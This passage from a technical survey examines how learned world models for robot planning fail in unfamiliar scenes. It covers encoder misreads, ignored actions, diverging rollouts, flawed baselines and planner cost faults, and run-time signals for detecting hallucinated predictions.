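**The encoder misrepresents the scene.** The encoder and decoder can turn an unfamiliar scene into the nearest familiar one. In one study, a model given an image of a new maze reconstructed it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training set. Because this happens before any prediction, the rollout continues in the wrong maze. The study measures reconstruction quality in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared pixel error. The model scored 38.3 on ten training tasks and 17.3 on the ten unseen ones, which is roughly 125 times the error. Wan 2.1 VAE,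 an off-the-shelf video encoder trained on a much larger dataset, scored about 36.5 on both.

**The predictor ignores the action.** The rollout looks fine but would look much the same whatever the agent did. To test for this, the researchers compute the one-step prediction error with the recorded actions, then again with the actions shuffled across examples. If the model uses its action input, the wrong actions raise the error. They count actions as ignored when the ratio of the second error to the first is below 1.1. The ratio was 1.59 on ten of the training tasks and 1.12 on the unseen tasks. A high ratio shows that the model responds to the action, but the response may still be wrong. A ratio near 1 is not a fault in situations where the action makes little difference.

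**The rollout drifts into impossible events.** In Pong, for instance, the ball scores and then jumps back into play. This failure is more specific than ordinary compounding error and occurs mostly in states that the training data rarely cover. The researchers count a rollout as diverged when it is no closer to the true video than a still copy of the last real frame. Rollouts were 3.0 decibels better than the still frame on the ten training tasks and 12.4 decibels worse on the unseen tasks.

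The stages are hard to judge separately because each one inherits the errors of the one before. Hansen and Wang showed this by fine-tuning on 50 random-action trajectories per task. When they fine-tuned only the predictor, the action ratio on unseen tasks rose to 1.73, so the model had learned to respond to actions. But its rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than a still frame. When they fine-tuned the encoder and decoder too, the rollouts beat the still frame by 2.7 decibels. Some of this gap arises because the measure compares images, so a model whose decoder can't render the scene scores poorly however good its predictor is.

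### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) studies the last row of the table, where only the combination is new. Its best example is Avoid-T, which has the same canvas, pusher and block as Push-T, but the pusher has to reach one of four corner regions without touching the block. This is easier than pushing a block, and a model that had learned how the pusher moves should manage it.

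The argument for why it might not goes as follows. In expert recordings, a pusher far from the block nearly always heads toward it. Suppose the expert always took the same action $\pi(z)$ in a given state $z$, and let $T(z,a)$ be what really happens after action $a$. Then a network that outputs

$$\hat T(z,a) = T(z,\pi(z))$$

for every $a$ makes no error on the recordings, although it ignores its action input completely. Real Push-T recordings contain noise, so the incentive to ignore the action is weaker than in this extreme case.

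The benchmark has eight such variants, built from four existing tasks, with 400 test episodes for each. To make sure that only the combinations are new, the researchers check every factor separately, such as the pusher's position, the block's position, its angle and the action:

1. At least 99% of the test values must lie between the smallest and largest training values. (Angles skip this check, because a circle has no smallest value.)
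2. At least 95% must lie close enough to the training average, where "close enough" is the distance that takes in 99% of the training data. The distance accounts for how the training data spread and correlate.
3. At least 95% must lie where the training data are reasonably dense, which means denser than around the sparsest 1% of training points.

Every factor in every variant passed. A separate density estimate on all the factors together (seven numbers for Push-T) then shows how much of each variant consists of factor combinations that are rare in training.

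The table gives planning success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds, for eight models trained only on the original tasks, Push-T and Insert-Peg. In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, the Sensorimotor World Model, DriftWorld and IRASim receive images. The Sensorimotor World Model has the same kind of encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer the action from two consecutive latent states. DriftWorld generates future images directly in pixels, and IRASim generates them in a compressed form. The other three models receive the true positions and angles instead of an image, and their designs follow those of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and DriftWorld. All eight use the same planner, which executes 25 simulator steps before getting a new observation and can plan at most twice per episode.

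| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal | Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85 | 27 | 46 | 57 | 27 | 6 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85 | 85 | 32 | 51 | 70 | 24 |
| DINO-WM | 74 | 11 | 41 | 42 | 35 | 11 |
| DriftWorld | 43 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 63 | 19 |
| IRASim | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| True state, LeWorldModel design | 93 | 100 | 71 | 81 | 74 | 17 |
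| True state, DINO-WM design | 92 | 99 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 25 |
| True state, DriftWorld design | 89 | 99 | 54 | 76 | 71 | 19 |

Stack-T and Anti-goal require contact. In Stack-T the block must lie across the fixed green T to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal the pusher must move the block away from its usual target. Extract-Peg reverses Insert-Peg.

The contact tasks show that the trouble isn't only visual. Even with a predictor given the true state, success drops from 93% to 71% on Stack-T and from 74% to 17% on Extract-Peg. After five predictor steps, the three true-state predictors had errors 22 to 159 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T. These ratios are so large partly because the Push-T errors are tiny; the largest ratio corresponds to a rise from about 0.0002 to 0.036 in normalised units. Some of the drop in success could come from harder goals, and testing a planner that uses the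 real simulator as its model would show how much.

The results differ on Avoid-T, which the true-state predictors solve almost perfectly, so Push-T recordings contain enough information to learn how the pusher moves on its own. Four of the five image-based models still do badly (IRASim's score is uninformative, since it had already failed on Push-T). Yet their predictions on recorded Avoid-T trajectories were hardly worse than on Push-T. One-step error rose by 42% for LeWorldModel and 14% for DINO-WM, and it fell by 29% for DriftWorld, even though DriftWorld's success rate dropped to zero.

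One possible reason is that the planner tries actions that aren't in the recordings, and the model mispredicts their effects. Nam and colleagues looked for this by feeding LeWorldModel nine actions from the same state and measuring how much its internal values changed. The values changed less in regions where expert behaviour was most predictable, which fits this explanation. But the researchers note that low sensitivity doesn't prove the predictions are wrong. The true-state predictors also learned from Push-T recordings, and they didn't fail.

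The planner's cost function may be a likelier cause. On Avoid-T, the start and goal images differ mainly in the position of a small disc, and a distance computed over the whole image or latent state may barely reflect that difference. The Sensorimotor World Model was the only image-based model that kept its success rate. Its training forces the latent state to record whatever the action changed, which on Push-T is mainly the pusher's position. This explanation is only a guess, because the model also uses one past frame instead of three. It also did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

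The two-room navigation task supports the same conclusion. Only the agent's position changes, so every test image looks familiar. On a variant with a new route, LeWorldModel's rollout error over five predictor steps fell slightly, but its planning success dropped from 89% to 81%. DriftWorld's error fell by about 99%, but its planning success dropped from 90% to 73%. Planning success stayed at 100% for DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model. In the other tasks, familiar factors can combine into an image the encoder has never seen, so unseen combinations sometimes cause encoder failures too.

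### Is it mainly missing data?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and that this explains all three kinds. Their evidence is fairly good. On the four tasks they mapped, the errors occurred at the edges of the region the recordings visited. Drawing training examples evenly across tasks, which gives short tasks more weight, reduced all three kinds of failure. However, they tested only one architecture at one size, in simulation. In their tests, the number of training frames for a task, the simplest measure of coverage, barely predicted whether the model would ignore actions or diverge on that task, with scores of 0.60 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Frame counts are a crude measure, though, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little.

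The claim is also hard to refute, because almost any mistake on an unfamiliar input can be blamed on missing data afterwards. Comparing models trained on recordings of the same task is more informative, and here representation clearly matters. On Avoid-T, the Sensorimotor World Model reached 85% and LeWorldModel 27%, with the same type of network. Toso and colleagues added a small encoder on top of DINO-WM's frozen features and trained it to place states close together when they lead to similar futures. A background that doesn't affect the future then has little influence on the latent state. This made planning more robust to new backgrounds and moving distractors, even though no training recordings contained them.

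Pretrained encoders make it harder to tell a representation problem from a coverage problem. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder from the task alone, collapsed when objects changed colour. DINO-WM, which uses frozen pretrained features, degraded only moderately, and a model that first divides the same kind of features into separate objects did best. The researchers attribute most of this robustness to the pretrained features. That is an effect of representation but also of coverage, because the encoder was trained on an enormous variety of images. A changed background colour was difficult for all three models, which fits the maze result.

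There is less evidence that the predictor's architecture matters. The three true-state predictors take in the action in different ways but differ by at most 17 points on any task in the table. The scores of all three drop on every contact task.

Nam and colleagues offer an idea that explains much of this pattern. When a pusher moves in open space, its next position depends only on its current position and the action, so training data that cover positions and actions are enough, even if many block poses are missing. Once the pusher touches the block, the outcome depends on both positions, the block's angle and the action together, and recordings cover that larger space thinly. The researchers prove that a model that has learned such local rules correctly will also be accurate on new combinations, as long as the inputs to each rule are familiar. The proof assumes that the model has found the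 rules, and they don't claim that training on expert recordings achieves this.

Missing coverage therefore seems the best explanation for failures during contact. For new backgrounds and for Avoid-T, what the encoder keeps and how the planner measures distance matter at least as much. With a frozen model, extra observations of the new scene can correct a predictor that has the wrong physics, but they won't help much if the latent state leaves out what the planner needs.

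### A short diagnostic procedure

Four tests narrow down the cause. They need a short recording from the new setting, with images and the actions between them, and a similar one from a familiar setting for comparison. The order matters because the later tests rely on the encoder.

1. **Reconstruct a frame.** Encode an image from the new scene, decode it and compare the two, looking at positions, shapes and walls before colours. If the walls have moved or an L-shaped block has turned into a T, the scene is outside what the encoder and decoder can represent. A wrong colour alone proves little, since the decoder may be at fault. For a model without a decoder, find the training images whose latent states lie closest to that of the new image. If they show a different arrangement, suspect the encoder.

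2. **Shuffle the actions.** Compute the one-step error with the recorded actions and again with the actions swapped between examples. A ratio below about 1.1 suggests that the predictor is ignoring them. Do this separately for moments with and without contact, and for states near and far from the block, because a good average can hide a region where the model doesn't respond.

3. **Test one step.** Start from real images, predict the next latent state and compare it with the encoding of the image that followed. This estimates $\varepsilon$. If the error is high even while the pusher moves freely, the cause is probably the picture or the camera angle. If it is high only during contact, suspect the shape or the dynamics, and a block that consistently travels less far than predicted points to extra weight or friction. If it is high only for certain pairs of position and direction, the model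 probably lacks that combination. This test can't catch an encoder that misreads every frame in the same way. An encoder that always sees the old maze will agree with a predictor that does too.

4. **Test many steps.** Roll the model out over the planner's full horizon and compare the result with the real outcome and with a copy of the last real frame. If single steps are accurate but the rollout does no better than the copy, the predictor is amplifying its own small errors. Include action sequences of the kind that the planner proposes, as far as it is safe to execute them, because a rollout along the usual actions can look good while the others are wrong. If the model passes all four tests and planning still fails, check the planner's cost next. Maes and colleagues found on Push-T that prediction error correlates poorly with planning success, and on Avoid-T the one-step errors gave almost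 no warning.

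## Measuring how much prediction and planning degrade

An unfamiliar block colour may cause a world model to fail two more tasks in a hundred or ninety more, and the right response depends on the size of that increase. Small choices in the comparison, such as the baseline, can greatly change the measured loss. One published Push-T table shows a model losing about 81 percentage points on average when colours, sizes and shapes change. A later table uses the same measurements with a different baseline and shows a loss of about 7 points.

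### A procedure

1. Fix the baseline. Choose one checkpoint, one planner with all its settings, a step budget and a list of starts and goals, and keep them for every test. Maes and colleagues take the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 simulator steps apart, so the goal is certainly reachable, and give the agent 50 steps to get there.
2. Change one factor and hold it for the whole episode. A block that changes colour from frame to frame tests sensitivity to noise instead. The goal picture needs the same change, or the planner will try to match the colour as well as the position.
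3. Record the error against the horizon. Replay recorded actions, roll the model out, and store the error after each step separately. An average over the rollout hides whether the error started high, which suggests the encoder, or grew quickly, which suggests the predictor.
4. Run the planner on the same episodes in the familiar and the changed setting, and record the success rate in each.
5. Repeat with other random seeds. The planner samples its candidate actions, so two runs on identical episodes can give different success rates.

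Changing where the starts and goals come from is a distribution shift, and it can also make the task harder. In simulation, running the same episodes with the real simulator as the planner's model helps separate that added difficulty from the world model's errors.

### What each measure records

The cheapest measure is the squared error in latent space, averaged over the $D$ numbers in a latent state:

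$$d_h = \frac{1}{D}\,\|\hat z_h - z_h\|^2$$

It needs no decoder, and it can compare one model with itself on two settings. It can't compare two models, because each encoder chooses its own units. Suppose an engineer halves every output of the encoder and adjusts the predictor to match:

$$E'(o) = \tfrac12 E(o), \qquad f'(z,a) = \tfrac12 f(2z,a)$$

Every predicted cost falls by 75%, so the planner ranks its candidates in the same order and picks the same plan. The latent error also falls by 75%, although the predictions are no better.

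Real models' latent states differ in scale. LeWorldModel's training pushes them toward a standard normal distribution, while DINO-WM's inherit the scale of the DINOv2 features. They also differ in content. DINO-WM represents each image patch separately, including many patches of empty canvas that are easy to predict because they never change, while LeWorldModel uses one short vector for the whole image. An encoder that left out the block altogether would make prediction even easier.

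Dividing by the error of a model that predicts no change removes the units:

$$r_h = \frac{\|\hat z_h - z_h\|^2}{\|z_0 - z_h\|^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the rollout beats a still copy of the first frame. But the ratio doesn't capture errors in anything the model's encoder ignores. If a simulator supplies the true positions, a small extra network can learn to predict the block's position from the latent state, which makes the position error in pixels comparable across models. This network also learns from familiar scenes, though, so it may be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

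Models that produce images allow a direct comparison with the real frame. The structural similarity index, SSIM, slides a small window over both images and compares their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Identical images score 0, so lower is better. LPIPS usually matches human judgement better, because small differences in texture that people don't notice have little effect on it.

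Both scores can miss errors in small objects when computed over the whole frame. Most of a Push-T image is blank canvas, so a rollout that loses the pusher completely can still have an SSIM close to 1. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video models of robots, therefore scores only the regions that contain the robot arm and the objects it handles. In a test on real frames, heavy blur on the background alone left its score at 100, while the same blur inside those regions lowered it to 43.7 in one example and 27.5 in another.

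Planning success rate matters most to someone who wants the robot to work, but it depends on the planner, the cost function, the step budget and the definition of success as well as on the model. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-scoring plan that DINO-WM's planner had found on each of 64 Push-T tasks. The block reached its goal in 53 tasks, but only 44 met the official criterion, which requires both the block and the pusher to end in the right place.

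### Two tables with the same numbers

In February 2026 Maes and colleagues tested their retrained DINO-WM on Push-T, making thirteen changes, one at a time, to the colour, size, angle, position, shape or speed of things in the scene. Success fell from 94% with no changes to between 4% and 20%, and they concluded that the model performs poorly under changes that leave the task the same. They separately reported 12% success on states from a random policy.

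In May, Maes and colleagues published a similar table for three models. One of them, PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), learns its encoder and predictor together like LeWorldModel but uses more loss terms to prevent collapse. The first row below comes from their main results and the others from the factor test. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
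|---|---|---|---|
| None, expert trajectories | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| None, factor test | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the fixed green T | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The two unchanged rows use the same models and the same task, yet DINO-WM scores 92% in one and 20% in the other. The factor test used trajectories from a random policy, according to the appendix caption for the full factor table, while the main results use expert trajectories. So the factor test combines two kinds of unfamiliarity: starts and goals that no expert would produce, and a change of colour, size or shape.

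This undermines the February conclusion. The February and May tables give the same DINO-WM success rates for all thirteen changes. Only the baseline with no change applied differs, at 94% in February and 20% in May. The February table almost certainly compared results from random-policy trajectories with a baseline from expert ones. The average success rate across the thirteen changes is about 13%, which gives the loss of 81 points from the 94% baseline but a loss of only 7 points from the matching 20%. Against the 12% that the researchers reported for random-policy states in February, there would be no loss.

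The correct baseline doesn't show that DINO-WM is robust either. Its success rate is only 20% to begin with, so it can fall by at most 20 points, and a few episodes could account for a drop to 18%. The larger drops, such as 20% to 4% for a pusher of another size, may be real. Nazirjonov and colleagues found only moderate losses for DINO-WM when objects changed colour, which would fit the small colour effects here, but this table isn't enough to confirm it.

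The claim that the other two models are brittle mostly holds. LeWorldModel and PLDM both average a success rate of about 19% over the thirteen changes, compared with 50.8% when nothing is changed. This is a drop of 32 points rather than the 75 that LeWorldModel's main result would suggest. A new canvas colour reduced both models' success rates to 6%. PLDM kept its success rate when the pusher changed shape.

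Even the May baseline may not be perfectly comparable with the factor results. Every factor result is a multiple of 2%, as 50 episodes would produce, but no number of successes out of 50 gives the baseline's 50.8%. That figure matches 130 successes out of 256, the number of trajectories that Maes and colleagues used in another experiment. The unchanged runs for LeWorldModel and PLDM therefore probably covered different episodes from the changed ones. Running the factor test on expert trajectories, with one change at a time on the same episodes, would separate the two kinds of unfamiliarity.

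It is also unclear why random-policy goals are so hard. Random motion often leaves the block where it was, so many of these goals may only require moving the pusher. Most image-based models did badly at this on Avoid-T in tests by Nam and colleagues.

Maes and colleagues ran two further visual tests. In the first, they placed solid squares at random positions in the image and increased their number. All the models tolerated a few squares and then degraded quickly. The researchers describe the decline as quadratic, so each additional square did more damage than the one before. Because the squares can cover the block or the pusher, this test mixes distraction with lost information. In the second, they varied the canvas colour for LeWorldModel. Success stayed high for greens and for colours near the original white, but collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. They link the tolerance for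 green to the green T in the standard scene. A single average for canvas colour could therefore vary widely depending on which colours a test samples.

### Why prediction error says little about a single plan

Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans. They used four sets of 256 Push-T trajectories, each less familiar than the last: expert training data, unseen expert data, random-policy data, and random-policy data with every factor changed. Errors rose from set to set for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, but within each set the errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure.

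This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Error and failure do rise together between sets. LeWorldModel's success rate falls from 94% on expert goals to 50.8% on random-policy goals, while its error rises. Within a set, however, the error fails to identify the bad plans. As a simple example of how this can happen, suppose a planner chooses between plan A, which would really end at a cost of 0.2, and plan B, which would end at 0.5.

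| Prediction error in the cost | Predicted cost of A | Predicted cost of B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for both plans | 1.2 | 1.5 | A (right) |
| 0.4 for A, none for B | 0.6 | 0.5 | B (wrong) |

The average error is five times larger in the first row, yet only the second row leads to a bad choice. Jia and colleagues turn this into a bound. They write the planner's cost for an action sequence $a$ as the real cost plus an error:

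$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

Let $\sigma$ measure the part of the error that varies between candidates, since only that part can change the choice. If the errors average zero and don't depend on the real costs, then the plan with the lowest predicted cost among $N$ candidates is on average worse than the best one by at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For the 9,000 candidates in Jia and colleagues' planner, the bound is about $8.5\sigma$, and for four times as many it is about $9.2\sigma$. A longer search is more likely to find a good plan, but also more likely to find one that the model overrates. The proof assumes a fixed list of candidates, but the cross-entropy method picks new candidates near the ones that scored well. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a prediction to test, not as a guarantee.

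A rise in the same model's latent error on a new scene is good evidence that something has changed, but latent error is a poor basis for predicting which plans will fail or for choosing between two models. A better offline test is to record several different action sequences from the same starting state and check whether the model ranks their outcomes correctly.

### Planners that leave the familiar actions

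Among the models that Maes and colleagues trained on the Push-T expert data, TD-MPC2 did far worse than the rest. TD-MPC2 is a world model that learns to predict rewards and long-term value, and it normally improves by acting in the environment and training on the results. Trained only on recorded data, it reached 12% on Push-T and 4% on a task with a robot arm and a cube. A policy that imitates the expert reached 75% and 84%.

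They conjecture that TD-MPC2 proposes actions unlike any in the recordings, which cause its predictor to make errors. Two checks support this explanation. Their version of TD-MPC2 matched a standard reinforcement-learning baseline when trained online on simulated control tasks, so a programming mistake is an unlikely cause. They also projected latent states onto a plane and found that the expert's trajectories stay inside the region of the training data, while those from TD-MPC2's own policy soon leave it.

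The projection shows that the drift happens, but not that the predictor's mistakes cause the failures. TD-MPC2 also relies on learned values, which are just as untested for actions that no expert took, and the experiment doesn't separate the two sources of error. LeWorldModel reached 94% on the same recordings with a planner that starts from random action sequences, so unfamiliar actions alone don't make planning fail.

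There is still reason to expect larger errors in planning than in tests on recorded actions. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the distance to the goal does not require the actions or the predicted states to resemble the training data. The search can therefore choose actions that trigger model errors rarely seen in the recordings.

### When the score is at fault

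The success rate can be low even when the model predicts well. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied models like LeWorldModel with planners that optimise a long action sequence but execute only its beginning. The usual cost scores the predicted state at the end of the sequence, but the agent replans before reaching that state. A plan that waits for four steps and reaches the goal on the fifth scores as well as one that sets off immediately. If the agent executes one step and replans, it may wait again.

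Scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan that the agent executes restored performance on Push-T and on the two-room navigation task. Summing costs along the way restored performance on most of a broader set of standard tasks. Both changes affected only the planner, so the original failures were not evidence against the model.

On a harder navigation problem, in which the agent has to head away from the goal to reach a distant door, planning with the best scoring function of this kind succeeded 26.5% of the time. A planner that set intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. However, simply retrieving the nearest recorded behaviour also did well, so it is hard to judge how much the world model contributed to the higher figures.

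*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) proposes a strict test for this kind of fault. The latent state must contain the information the task needs, the planner's metric must rank candidate plans poorly, and a different metric must improve control with the same model, episodes and controller. In its navigation example, a planner using plain latent distance stops near a wall because the goal is close in a straight line, while one using a metric based on travel time follows the route through the door.

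Jia and colleagues found the opposite fault on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. They computed the same cost on the frames the simulator reached and on the model's predictions of those frames. They then measured AUROC, here the chance that a successful plan receives a lower cost than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The AUROC was 0.94 on the real frames and 0.54 on the predicted ones, so the cost was sound and the predictions were at fault.

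The same study also used a simple probe to separate bad searches from bad predictions. Each test goal comes from a recorded action sequence, so a working solution is known and can be scored with the planner's cost function. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the model scored a failing plan at least as well as the working one. On unseen Push-T episodes, the search missed the better-scoring solution in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and in 23 of 28 for JEPA-WM, a similar model that also predicts DINOv2 features. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the planner's own candidates.

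The type of failure also depended on the model's accuracy. Reducing the numerical precision of the Push-T models changed most of their failures from missed solutions to wrong rankings. Placing the goal twice as far away caused the same change in half of DINO-WM's failures. Unfamiliar scenes also raise prediction errors, so they would probably shift failures toward wrong rankings too, and a larger search would then stop helping. The probe takes one extra rollout per failed episode, so it is worth adding to any measurement of planning success.

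A high success rate can also hide poor scoring of candidate actions. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the candidates that the planners of DINO-WM and JEPA-WM consider. Planning succeeded in 91% of episodes in a maze, but the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning made up for the weak score. The planners often found a successful candidate but didn't choose it because another scored better. In contrast, better choices among recorded candidates could have prevented only 3 of the 20 Push-T failures that Jia and colleagues examined in detail. The two studies may disagree because they used different mixes of tasks. Either way, replanning less often in a new setting could reduce success far more than the 91% suggests.

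### Large video models against real robots

In WorldOracle (October 2026), Duan and colleagues give a model the first camera image and the exact sequence of robot commands, then compare the video it generates with a recording of what the real robot did. The 335 test episodes cover picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers, with two robot types and with human hands. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes fail, which matters because a model trained mostly on successes may show the gripper holding a fruit that the real gripper missed.

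The overall result for a single camera combines three scores, each from 0 to 100. The first is for the physical outcome, which a vision-language model checks against short statements such as "the red drawer is open". The second measures how close the arm and objects are to their real positions, and the third measures image quality in the areas showing them. When people compared pairs of videos, their judgments matched the scores 88% to 93% of the time.

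World models predict a robot's arm much better than the objects it touches. On the AgiBot G2 robot, over the first 30 seconds, IRASim's spatial alignment was 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the manipulated objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models showed this gap on every type of robot and on human hands. As with the pusher and the block on Push-T, motion caused by contact is harder to predict. Part of the gap could come from the measurement, since small objects have fewer image patches to match, but IRASim's gap of 50 points seems too large for that to be the only cause.

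Errors also build up over time. The AgiBot episodes last about two minutes, and the table gives scores for the first 30 seconds and for whole episodes.

| Model | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, whole episode | Spatial alignment, first 30 s | Spatial alignment, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
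| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

The whole-episode score includes the first 30 seconds, so the score for the later part alone must be lower. If every second counts equally, alignment after the first 30 seconds averages only about 6 for DreamDojo and about 71 for GE-Sim 2.0. The ranking also changes between the 30-second test and whole episodes. IRASim rises from last to second, and Cosmos 3 drops from second to last. GE-Sim 2.0 may lead because it receives its commands as maps aligned with the image pixels, but it also differs from the others in training data and architecture.

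The physical outcome score can fall more slowly than the others. On human hands, one model's outcome score stayed at about 56 while its alignment fell from 57 to 24. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that models preserve rough physical plausibility over long rollouts. But in the fruit task, for example, the statements can cover every fruit in view, including those nobody touches, so a model probably earns some credit for leaving objects where they were.

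Long-horizon accuracy also matters when engineers use video models to test robot policies without running the robot. *GigaWorld-1* paired more than 324,000 simulated policy rollouts with real executions and found that the quality of such a test depends mainly on whether long rollouts stay consistent with the robot's actions.

The scenes were only partly new to the models. For the AgiBot, Duan and colleagues collected 1,779 training episodes of the same four tasks and fine-tuned each model on them. The test episodes added fruit of new colours and sizes, new containers, unseen tablecloths and different lighting, but still shared some of their appearance with the training episodes. For the other robot, YAM, the models trained on a public dataset whose scenes look quite different from the test scenes. The models for human hands received no additional training.

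This makes WorldOracle a test of partly unfamiliar scenes without a familiar baseline, so it can't separate the error caused by the new tablecloth from the error the same model would have made on the old one. Duan and colleagues warn against comparing the robots directly, but they also suggest that models did worse on YAM because its training data matched less well. In their tables, GE-Sim 2.0 and Ctrl-World did score lower overall on YAM than on the AgiBot, but the other three models scored higher, both over 30 seconds and over whole episodes. YAM also has no water-pouring task, so the two robots' averages cover different tasks. A paired version of the benchmark, which replays the same commands on the same objects with a familiar tablecloth and then a new one, would isolate the error caused by the new tablecloth.

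## Deciding at run time how far to trust a prediction

A robot choosing its next push can't yet compare the model's prediction with what really happens, so it needs some other sign that a rollout has gone wrong. Some signs come from the model itself and are available before the robot moves. The most direct sign, the difference between the prediction and the next camera image, is available only afterwards.

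### Warning signals inside a generative model

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels or further training. They design each one to detect one of the three kinds of hallucination they distinguish: a misread scene, an ignored action, and a rollout that drifts into impossible events.

The round-trip residual is meant to catch misread scenes. It decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change:

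$$u_r = \|\hat z - E(D(\hat z))\|$$

Here $D$ is the decoder. Decoding and re-encoding a latent state that describes a familiar scene returns it almost unchanged. If the state describes something the decoder can't draw, such as half a wall, the decoded image doesn't match it, and re-encoding that image gives a different state. The check can miss cases where the encoder has replaced an unfamiliar maze with one from training, because the resulting latent state is familiar and may well come back almost unchanged. The frame-reconstruction test described earlier would help catch this error, and the robot already has the camera image the test requires.

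Flow instability is meant to catch ignored actions. At each refinement step of a generative prediction (eight in Hansen and Wang's sampling), the model has a guess $\hat x_1$ at the finished latent state. The signal is how far this guess moves from one step to the next, averaged over the second half of the steps:

$$u_f = \text{average of } \|\hat x_1^{(k+1)} - \hat x_1^{(k)}\|$$

When the past frames and the action determine the outcome clearly, the guess settles early. When they tell the predictor little, it keeps moving.

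Inter-seed variance is meant to catch drifting rollouts. The model makes the same prediction $N$ times from different random noise, with the same past and the same action:

$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat z^{(i)} - \bar z\|^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average prediction. If the seeds already disagree about the next step, a longer rollout will probably fan out. This is the most expensive signal, because it multiplies the cost of predicting by $N$. Flow instability costs almost nothing, since the sampler computes the guesses anyway.

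All three rise when a lot is happening in the scene, even if the model is predicting well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by $m$, the typical change in the latent state per step:

$$u^{\text{norm}} = u/m$$

Suppose the latent state changes by 0.50 per step in a fast arcade game, and the uncertainty signal is 0.10. In Push-T, with a slow-moving pusher, the change is 0.02 and the signal is also 0.02. The raw signal is five times higher for the game. Dividing each signal by the per-step change $m$ gives 0.2 for the game and 1.0 for Push-T, where the model's uncertainty is as large as the movement. A robot can keep a running estimate of $m$ as it works.

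Hansen and Wang tested the signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal's rank correlation with the rollout's error had an absolute value of about 0.80. They measured this error against the true video, relative to the error from repeating the last real frame. They also calculated the AUROC, here the chance that a bad case gets a stronger warning than a good one.

| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout diverged |
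|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

Scene motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the three signals do. This is probably because divergence means failing to beat a still copy, which is nearly perfect when the scene hardly moves. Dividing by motion raises the signals in those scenes, so some of the 0.92 to 0.94 may have little to do with the model's uncertainty. The signals have a clearer advantage over scene motion in predicting ignored actions.

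These AUROC figures also compare whole tasks, and all 200 tasks were in the training data. They show that the signals can identify tasks that a model handles badly, but a robot needs to identify the moments within a task that the model handles badly. There is some evidence that the signals respond to unfamiliar scenes. The normalised round-trip residual averaged 3.86 on the ten unseen tasks and 1.33 on ten familiar ones.

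### MEND: a detector for frozen models

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel make one prediction without noise, so there are no seeds to compare or refinement steps to monitor. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) adds a small separate network that learns what real transitions look like and uses it to check the frozen model's predictions.

They count a prediction as hallucinated if the predicted state could not really have come next. Either no action leads there from the present state, as when the agent has passed through a wall, or some action does but not the one taken. Bayes' rule separates the two cases. If $z$ is the present state, $\hat z$ the predicted one and $a$ the action, then

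$$p(\hat z \mid z, a) \propto p(\hat z \mid z)\; p(a \mid z, \hat z)$$

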